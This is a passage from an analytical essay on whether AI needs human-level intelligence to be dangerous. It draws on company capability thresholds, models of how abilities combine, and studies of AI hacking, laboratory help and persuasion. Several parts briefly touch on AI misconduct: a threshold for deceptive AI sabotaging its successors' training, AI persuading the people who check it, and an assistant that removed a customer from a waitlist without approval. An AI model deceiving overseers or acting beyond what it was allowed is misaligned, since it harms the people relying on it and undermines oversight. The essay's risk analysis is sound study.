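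The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, the company promised to revise it for more capable models. Anthropic updates its own policy more often, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Both companies set a separate threshold for each kind of danger:

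| Threshold | What the AI must be able to do | What else it may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The novice |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "Critical" | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat unaided | The expert, or laboratory equipment |
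| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "Critical" | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Software tools |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Take the place of a specialist of whom the world has only a few hundred | A well-funded team |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Act on its own, and deceive people, moderately well | Extensive access, and people who depend on it |
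| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Computers for running experiments |

None of these thresholds measures overall intelligence. The automated research threshold comes closest to requiring excellence at everything, but it covers only one kind of work, and a model can meet it by speeding up progress without replacing every researcher. Several of the others can be met by satisfying either of two conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first "Critical" rating, which was for cybersecurity and did not depend on the model's skill at persuasion or laboratory work.

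The thresholds don't prove premise 4 wrong, since they rest on the companies' own judgements about how harm would happen. If helping novices did not lead to more attacks, a model could cross the threshold for helping them without being dangerous. The thresholds are also hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated research then in force, but admitted that reaching that conclusion took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

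### Three ways abilities combine

In a compensatory task, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A student with a poor essay mark can still pass the course by doing well in the exam. In a conjunctive task, every ability has to reach a minimum level. A surgeon needs both steady hands and a knowledge of anatomy, and knowing more anatomy won't make up for a tremor. There may also be several ways to reach the same result, and then only one of them has to work. A burglar who can't pick the lock may still get in through a window.

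Write xᵢ for a system's score on ability i. A compensatory route is open if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T

where the weights w show how much each ability matters and T is the bar. A conjunctive route is open if xᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every ability i, where bᵢ is the bar for that ability. A system has a dangerous capability if at least one route to severe harm is open to it.

In two of the profiles used earlier to test whether minds can be ranked, machine A scores 160 for mathematics, 120 for programming, 80 for persuasion and 40 for planning, while B, the human standard, scores 100 on each. Suppose there are two routes to some severe harm. A technical route depends only on mathematics and programming, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and requires a weighted average of at least 130. A campaign route requires at least 90 on each of the four abilities.

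| | Technical route (weighted score of at least 130) | Campaign route (at least 90 on all four) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 144: open | Lowest score 40: closed |
| B alone | 100: closed | Lowest score 100: open |
| A with a partner or tool that raises persuasion and planning to 90 | 144: open | Lowest score 90: open |

A and B have the same average, so we can't tell from the average which routes are open to each. A is also a counterexample to premise 4. It is far below the human standard at planning and below it at persuasion, so it doesn't excel at nearly everything and seems unlikely to be good at gaining power. The technical route is still open to it. To defend premise 4, a sceptic has to show that no technical route to severe harm exists. That is a claim about computer networks, viruses and other things in the world, so we can't settle it by pointing out that intelligence has many dimensions.

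The route open to B is less realistic. If slightly below-average ability at four things were enough to cause severe harm, a large share of the population could already cause it, and it would fail OpenAI's test of being newly possible. A real campaign would presumably require more ability. If it required 110 on all four abilities, B could take neither route. B would then be a human-level machine with no dangerous capability, and one such case is enough to establish step 5, that human-level intelligence does not imply dangerous capability. So sceptics can give up premise 4 and keep their conclusion, but they would no longer have a reason to expect other human-level machines, such as A, to be harmless.

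The later version of A, which scores 200, 160, 120 and 110, could take either route alone, even with the campaign bar at 110. More generally, if extra ability never hinders a dangerous act, any mind that scores at least as high as a dangerous one on every ability is also dangerous.

Having many routes to harm matters most when the routes require different abilities. If ten routes all required a planning score of at least 90, A could not take any of them with its score of 40. A sceptic would have a much stronger argument if they identified an ability that every route requires and AI systems lack than if they only pointed out that AI systems' abilities are uneven.

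### Help from people and tools

In the last row of the table, the machine has not improved. If partners divide the work perfectly, their joint score on each ability is the higher of their two scores, so A and B together have 160, 120, 100 and 100. Real partners do worse, because someone has to notice which jobs the machine is bad at and take them over, and a novice who knows no chemistry can't tell good advice from bad.

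Even so, a human partner can greatly reduce what the machine has to do. The well-funded team in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. It lacks only a specialist, so the machine has to excel at only one thing. Premise 2, that people are uneven in ability, counts against the sceptics here, because every human attacker has gaps and a machine can be dangerous by filling one of them, however many gaps it has of its own.

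Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI removes bottlenecks to misuse, so one motivated person might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. They also argue that deception amplifies other dangerous capabilities, which suggests that adding up separate scores could understate the danger of a combination. But they present the lone attacker as a possibility, and showing that AI has removed a particular bottleneck would take an experiment with people doing the work.

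Access can also make up for a lack of ability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI requires only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, because the system would already have access to sensitive assets and people would rely on it. The company thinks the threshold is most likely to apply first to systems used inside AI companies. These systems could interfere with the training of their successors, which an outsider could do only with exceptional hacking skill.

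Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach the same conclusion about premise 4 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that some harmful outcomes don't require broad excellence, because a narrow capability can have serious consequences if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. Several moderate abilities can also be effective when combined in a suitable workflow. They also argue that a high score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a system can reliably plan, use tools or carry out tasks. In their view, high and low scores can both be misleading if the evaluator ignores what the system is connected to.

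### Substitution

"Human-level" is a convenient threshold, but people use it in place of several other thresholds, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to attempt a takeover. Each of these requires its own set of abilities, and it is hard to think of a harm that requires every ability people have. An AI's inability to do something is reassuring only if some harm requires that ability. For example, programs have beaten people at StarCraft, a war game, without being able to feel emotion.

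Machines may not need the abilities that people rely on for the same task. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov almost certainly had the better intuition for which positions were promising. Deep Blue made up for this by examining about 200 million positions a second. It won without the intuition that an observer in 1990 might reasonably have thought a computer would need to beat the champion.

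The technical route allows the same kind of substitution. A's mathematics contributes 0.6 × 160 = 96 of the 130 points required, so A needs only 34 more from programming, which takes a score of 85. A could succeed even if it were worse than an average person at programming, one of the two abilities the route depends on.

Even on a route that requires several abilities at once, the first machine to succeed would probably not have a humanlike profile. Suppose A improved by the same amount on every ability. When its planning reached 90 and made the campaign route possible, its scores would be 210, 170, 130 and 90. Its planning would still be below the human standard, so someone waiting for it to match people at everything would not yet be worried.

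Go shows the limits of substitution. Programs had been far stronger than any professional for years when researchers found a simple way to beat them. A player slowly builds a loop of stones around one of the program's groups, and the program fails to recognise the threat. Even amateurs who learned this method could win. The programs had, surprisingly, outclassed the world's best players without reliably spotting a surrounded group, which is evidence for substitution. But the weakness also suggests that a machine with a hidden gap might lose to people who had time to study it. Sceptics can fairly say that a long struggle would give human defenders that time, whereas a single surprise attack would not.

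AI research falls between the compensatory and conjunctive cases. A machine without good taste in research questions might try every promising idea at once, provided that experiments were cheap. If some tasks still needed people, they would slow the work without stopping it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that the machine does and s is how many times faster it does that share. If AI did 60% of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole project would go 2.5 times as fast. Even if AI did 90%, the speed-up could not exceed tenfold. The pace of discovery might rise by less, and Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. A machine with serious weaknesses could still speed up research considerably,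 but the tasks it couldn't do would limit how far the acceleration went.

### The weakest link

The sceptics' best reply is to concede all this for attacks with one or two hard steps but defend premise 4 for the largest harms. To take over the world and keep it, a system might have to avoid detection, obtain money and computers, win people's cooperation, defeat armed opponents and then maintain its own power supply. If every step is necessary, the system is limited by its worst relevant ability. Being superb at hacking, for example, would not help with a step that depended on winning someone's trust.

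The analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki lends this some support. They describe an illustrative path to human extinction in which a hazardous AI process has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover. Each step needs its own argument and evidence. People live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure, so even a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further means of killing everyone. But preventing one step blocks only this path, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone assessing the overall risk must also look for others.

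A system that is good at every step of a long plan can still be likely to fail at the plan as a whole. If a plan has n steps and the system succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time. An even chance of success requires 99.3% reliability per step for 100 steps and 99.93% for 1,000. The number of steps means little without the success rate per step, because the same task can be described as one step at 90% or ten steps at about 99%.

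Uneven ability makes a long plan even less likely to succeed. Suppose 90 of a plan's 100 steps use a strong ability, with a 99.9% chance of success each, and ten use a weak one, with a 70% chance each. The plan succeeds with probability 0.999⁹⁰ × 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.6%. Perfecting the strong ability would raise this only to 2.8%, but improving the weak one to 90% would raise it to 32%. For a plan like this, progress in what AI already does well would add almost nothing to the danger.

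### Retries and error correction

These calculations assume that a single mistake ruins the plan, but people can usually correct their mistakes. A locksmith whose first key doesn't turn files it down and tries again. If the system could make up to three attempts at each of the ten weak steps, its chance of completing each one would rise from 70% to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. The chance that the whole plan succeeded would rise from 2.6% to about 70%, with no improvement in the underlying ability.

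Retrying works only if the system notices the mistake before it does lasting damage. Let c be the share of failures that it catches in time, and suppose it can keep trying after each one it catches. Its chance s of eventually completing a step is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, catching the failure and succeeding later:

s = p + (1 − p)cs, which gives s = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

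If the system can retry only the ten weak steps, the plan's chance of success depends heavily on c:

| Share of failures caught in time | Chance of completing a weak step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 82% | 13% |
| 90% | 96% | 60% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 88% |

Noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them. For a sceptic, the important weakness would be a system's inability to notice its own mistakes, which a benchmark that counts only correct answers won't reveal.

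The calculation also assumes that a second attempt has as good a chance as the first. A 70% success rate could instead mean that the system can always do 70% of such steps and can never do the other 30%. Retries would then be useless, and the plan's chance of success would stay at 2.6%. The Go programs were more like this, since the same trick kept working against them. Such a system would need a different approach to the step, or a person to do it.

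Whether an attacker can try again after the whole plan fails depends on the crime. If each attempt has a 2.6% chance of success, 27 independent attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. An online fraudster can easily make 27 attempts, and many copies of an AI system could make them at once. But a failed attempt to seize control of a country would put everyone on guard, making the next attempt harder. The weakest-link reply is therefore strongest for plans that depend on secrecy and allow only one try. It is much less reassuring about attacks that are easy to repeat, which can still kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

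People might lose control to AI without the AI having a secret plan. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another because machines seem to make them better or more cheaply. Each choice might be reasonable, yet together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge and reverse decisions. People would carry out many of the steps themselves, so the machine would not have to be good at deception or conquest. Delegation alone isn't enough, since a society that can still take decisions back has not lost control. The barrier on this route is people's willingness and ability to take decisions back, which may have little to do with the machine's weakest skill.

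## Evidence from hacking, biology and persuasion

AI systems do very well on written tests of programming, virology and argument. Sceptics who think AI is only book-smart expect it to do worse at breaking into a network, growing a virus or changing someone's mind. Researchers have now tested all three, and the results support the sceptics much more in the laboratory than in hacking or conversation.

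### Hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Within weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

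*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Rathod (2026) quotes Anthropic's security team as calling this skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" rather than the result of explicit training. If that is right, improving more academic skills also produced a practical and dangerous one. But hacking is closely related to programming, so this is weak evidence that a better programmer would also be a better negotiator.

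An attacker needs to be able to find a flaw and to build an exploit, the input or program that takes advantage of it. *Project Glasswing* mostly mentions these two skills together, but finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. The research organisation Epoch AI looked at the public evidence on each skill in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Mythos was a real jump in the ability to build exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who had considered the two models equal were relying on an early version of Mythos or on tests so easy that both models nearly got full marks. Anthropic was also most worried about exploits. *Measuring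 LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI scanners. When they tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos might match an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. Mythos's main advantage was that it wasted less of people's time, partly because a working exploit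 proves a flaw is real.

Benchmarks of this kind mostly test one skill at a time, while a real attack has many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

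These results show how quickly a long plan can become feasible as each step becomes more reliable. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. Finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. On that simple model, an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubled the rate of complete takeovers.

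The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct the models and check their work. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) casts doubt on the alarm, but quotes one person who said that Mythos found more flaws than its predecessors even with weaker instructions. That lowers the skill an attacker needs, which is a danger in itself.

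Gary Marcus is one of the best-known critics of claims that AI has reached human level. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he doubts that Mythos is AGI and calls the question a red herring, because "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm!" He in effect rejects premise 4, that severe danger requires excelling at nearly everything or at gaining power.

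### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 AI helped to expose a weakness in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI.

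PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October. The flaws they fixed could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in, as Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains. Website operators around the world, including government agencies, took their services offline as a precaution. Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Nine days after the release, Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely escaped mass hacking.

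Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's account that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. Whittaker's history is slightly different, and suggests that people had already seen trouble in the code and AI's new contribution was to show that someone could exploit it. Epoch AI found the same pattern with Mythos, where the clear gain was in exploiting flaws.

The case also shows how a human partner can make up for what a machine lacks. Calif's researchers chose the target and reported the problem to the people who could fix it, but a criminal group could have chosen the same target and kept the problem secret.

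### Why software suits AI

Software is unusually well suited to a machine that learned from text, because code is text and working on it requires no physical labour. An exploit usually works or fails within minutes, and the result is hard to misread because the program crashes or the attacker gets in. The system can practise on a private copy of the software, where a failure has almost no consequences and nobody sees it. It can also run many attempts in parallel.

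These conditions make retries easy, which makes up for a lot of unreliability. They also let developers train a model on thousands of problems and score each answer automatically. Part of the skill gap between academic and practical work disappears, because practical software problems often come with a way to check the answer.

The advantage is smaller on someone else's live network, because the attacker can't practice privately against the staff who monitor it and may get only one attempt before they respond. So a model could be superb at building exploits and still be mediocre at breaking into live networks.

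### Tacit knowledge and biological weapons

Biology is different because someone has to do the work by hand. On written tests, leading models beat experts at planning laboratory procedures and at working out why an experiment failed. But according to a long-standing argument about biological weapons, a lack of knowledge that people can write down was never the main obstacle to making them.

In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues that specialised know-how is a greater barrier to making bioweapons than money or materials, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. She interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American weapons programmes and examined the records of several others. Much of the know-how is tacit, and people acquire it by working in the laboratory with someone who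 already has it. Even generously funded programmes were slow and seldom achieved what their governments hoped for.

She argues that organisation matters as well as manual skill. Know-how spreads when scientists can talk freely, move between teams and learn from one another's failures. A secret programme has to restrict all of this to avoid detection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo in 1993, nobody died.

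One reply is that an AI tutor that looks at photographs and answers questions at any hour might replace some of the colleagues a secret group can't recruit. Another is that AI help keeps improving, so history may be a poor guide. The historical cases can't settle either point, since none of those programmes had such a tutor. An experiment with beginners in a real laboratory can at least test the first reply.

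### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment for the research organisation Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It was the largest and longest trial of its kind when published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI beforehand.

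The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants a procedure or told them which materials to use, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

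Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three central tasks: cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results show no sign of a benefit, but nine successes are too few to rule one out. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

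Other measures favoured AI slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had completed the step.

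They then pooled the data from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range of 0.7 to 2.4. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, this would give a success rate with AI of about 9%, with a range of 5% to 16%. So AI from mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little, but almost certainly did not make most of them competent virologists.

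The written tests had suggested that AI would help more than it did. One likely reason is that experts write the questions on those tests, while a beginner doesn't know which question to ask and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more of the same use might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

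### What the trial means for the tacit-knowledge argument

The low completion rates fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that laboratory work is harder than it looks on paper, but the cell culture results fit it less well. Cell culture supposedly depends on tacit skills that a beginner learns from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it with no mentor and no AI. Cell culture was also the task where AI seemed to help most.

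The models did worse at DNA assembly, where part of the difficulty was identifying the right sequences and materials. The models often gave participants the wrong ones. A better model could fix that without any practical understanding of laboratory work. This supports the reply that assistance keeps improving, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. But it doesn't show how much a newer model would help, because people could still fail at the next manual step.

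The trial also left out much of what a weapons maker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials in secret, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, all of which made the trial easier than making a weapon. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined group would do both. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

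A small effect on beginners also doesn't imply a small effect on biologists, who already have the manual skills and can recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a well-funded team that lacks one rare specialist, and a trial of undergraduates provides little evidence about that team.

### Debaters and canvassers

Persuasion is the most direct test of the idea that AI is only book-smart, because persuasion is a social skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

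The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The researchers found some of them by running a tournament among 1,154 members of the public. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers, who typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them, earned £140 an hour. AI beat every group:

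| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

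In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mostly because it could produce a lot of information quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner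 got facts wrong.

This result counts against the sceptics' argument even if, as a sceptic could reasonably say, the AI won through book learning delivered at inhuman speed. The argument depends on book learning not being enough to win at a social task. Even at human speed, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world after those debaters had studied its methods. People also found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

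When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, so experienced negotiators or trusted friends might do better than the debaters did.

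### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and voice features and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks.

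One group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the covert argument's effect across all three questions was just detectable.

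One problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Exposure was this low even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, which they did because only a third of the group had encountered the subject in the first five weeks. They had chosen basic income partly because it comes up more easily than most political issues. Abortion, for example, appeared in 0.04% of conversations.

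But limited opportunity explains only part of the tenfold gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the chatbot reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Limited opportunity therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker message for a factor of about five. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

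The chatbot was weakly persuasive partly because its instructions let it raise the subject at most once in a relevant session. A determined company could push harder, but it would then be easier to catch. Even this mild version made people rate the chatbot as more biased and left them less willing to keep using it.

Critics of the alarm about AI persuasion see the same gap between experiments and the real world. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no sign of such power in the November 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign that sent chatbot messages got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Even if every voter who replied had moved by 13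 points, about the effect in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift among all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted, but polls can be wrong for many reasons, and advertising doesn't test how well AI persuades people in conversation. He also cites foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT and attracted almost no real audience. The ones he describes in detail come from OpenAI's first report on the subject, and he began his account of such operations in 2024, when models were much less capable.

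Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise separates the ability to persuade from real influence. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the influence is missing. If people don't give AI their attention, the barrier is circumstantial and could weaken as they consult AI about more things. If winning attention is itself a skill, as it is for a door-to-door canvasser, AI may still lack an important part of practical competence. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers supplied the audience in each one.

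### What lets knowledge become capability

Whether academic strength becomes practical capability seems to depend on a few features of the work:

| | Hacking | Laboratory biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs hands | No | Yes | Not in text |
| Time before a mistake shows | Often minutes | Often days | Unclear, and sometimes never |
| Cost of another attempt | Almost nothing on a private copy, high on a watched network | Materials and days of work | Another person's patience |
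| Whose help the AI needs | Someone to provide access | Someone at the bench | A willing listener |

Tadepalli thinks the crucial question is whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers will extend to fuzzy ones, and he treats persuasion as a sign that it may not. Quick, clear feedback helps explain why AI advanced so fast at hacking. But AI also beat world champions at political persuasion, which has no checkable answers. Such feedback therefore seems very helpful but not essential, at least where a large store of facts is enough.

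An AI depends on other people in all three domains, but in different ways. In biology, a beginner in the lab has to understand the AI's advice and notice when it is wrong, so the beginner's lack of skill limits what the two can do together. In persuasion, the person only has to keep reading. In hacking, the AI may need a person only to provide a target and a connection, so hacking comes closest to a counterexample to premise 4. A model that couldn't run a business or win an election could still help someone attack a poorly defended network.

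Several of these barriers could fall without any improvement in the AI. A trained biologist has the practical skill and judgement that a novice lacks, and an organisation that tells its staff to consult a chatbot every day gives it an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems might one day try to persuade the people who check them. Unlike most voters, who ignored the messages, these people would have to read them as part of their job.

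## Harm from strong ability joined to weak judgement

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) argued that the danger of AI lies in its weaknesses, which sceptics usually find reassuring. Like Kelly, he held that intelligence has many dimensions, and he expected AI systems to be brilliant in a few narrow areas and hopeless elsewhere. People who see a machine beat everyone at Go assume it is clever in other ways too, so they trust it with tasks it can't do. For example, a diagnosis program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. Bundy concluded that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that they endanger individuals but not humanity.

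Some recent harms fit that description well. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't undo the removal.

Bundy made exceptions for machines with enough control. He was among the scientists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles within seconds of launch, which left no time for a person to check the decision. A false alarm could have started a nuclear war. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off early-warning systems, and people had stepped in to prevent retaliation. The harm a dumb machine can do therefore depends on what it controls, and Bundy's claim that such machines endanger only individuals holds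 only while people keep them from controlling systems that could do wider harm.

The limit also depends on the machine being bad at carrying out its mistakes. Bundy's examples could each do one thing, so a misjudgement soon led to something the machine couldn't do. An AI agent that writes programs, opens accounts and looks for another route when blocked can get much further. Here judgement means recognising what situation one is in, what other people would permit and when to stop. With invented numbers, the chance of harm on a task is the chance of misjudging it times the chance of carrying out the resulting action:

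| | Chance of misjudging | Chance of carrying it out | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at both | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Strong execution, weak judgement | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Strong at both | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |

If none of the three systems has harmful goals, the uneven one is the most dangerous, ten times as dangerous as the one that is good at everything. Good judgement would make a system with harmful goals more dangerous.

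### Whether common sense comes with intelligence

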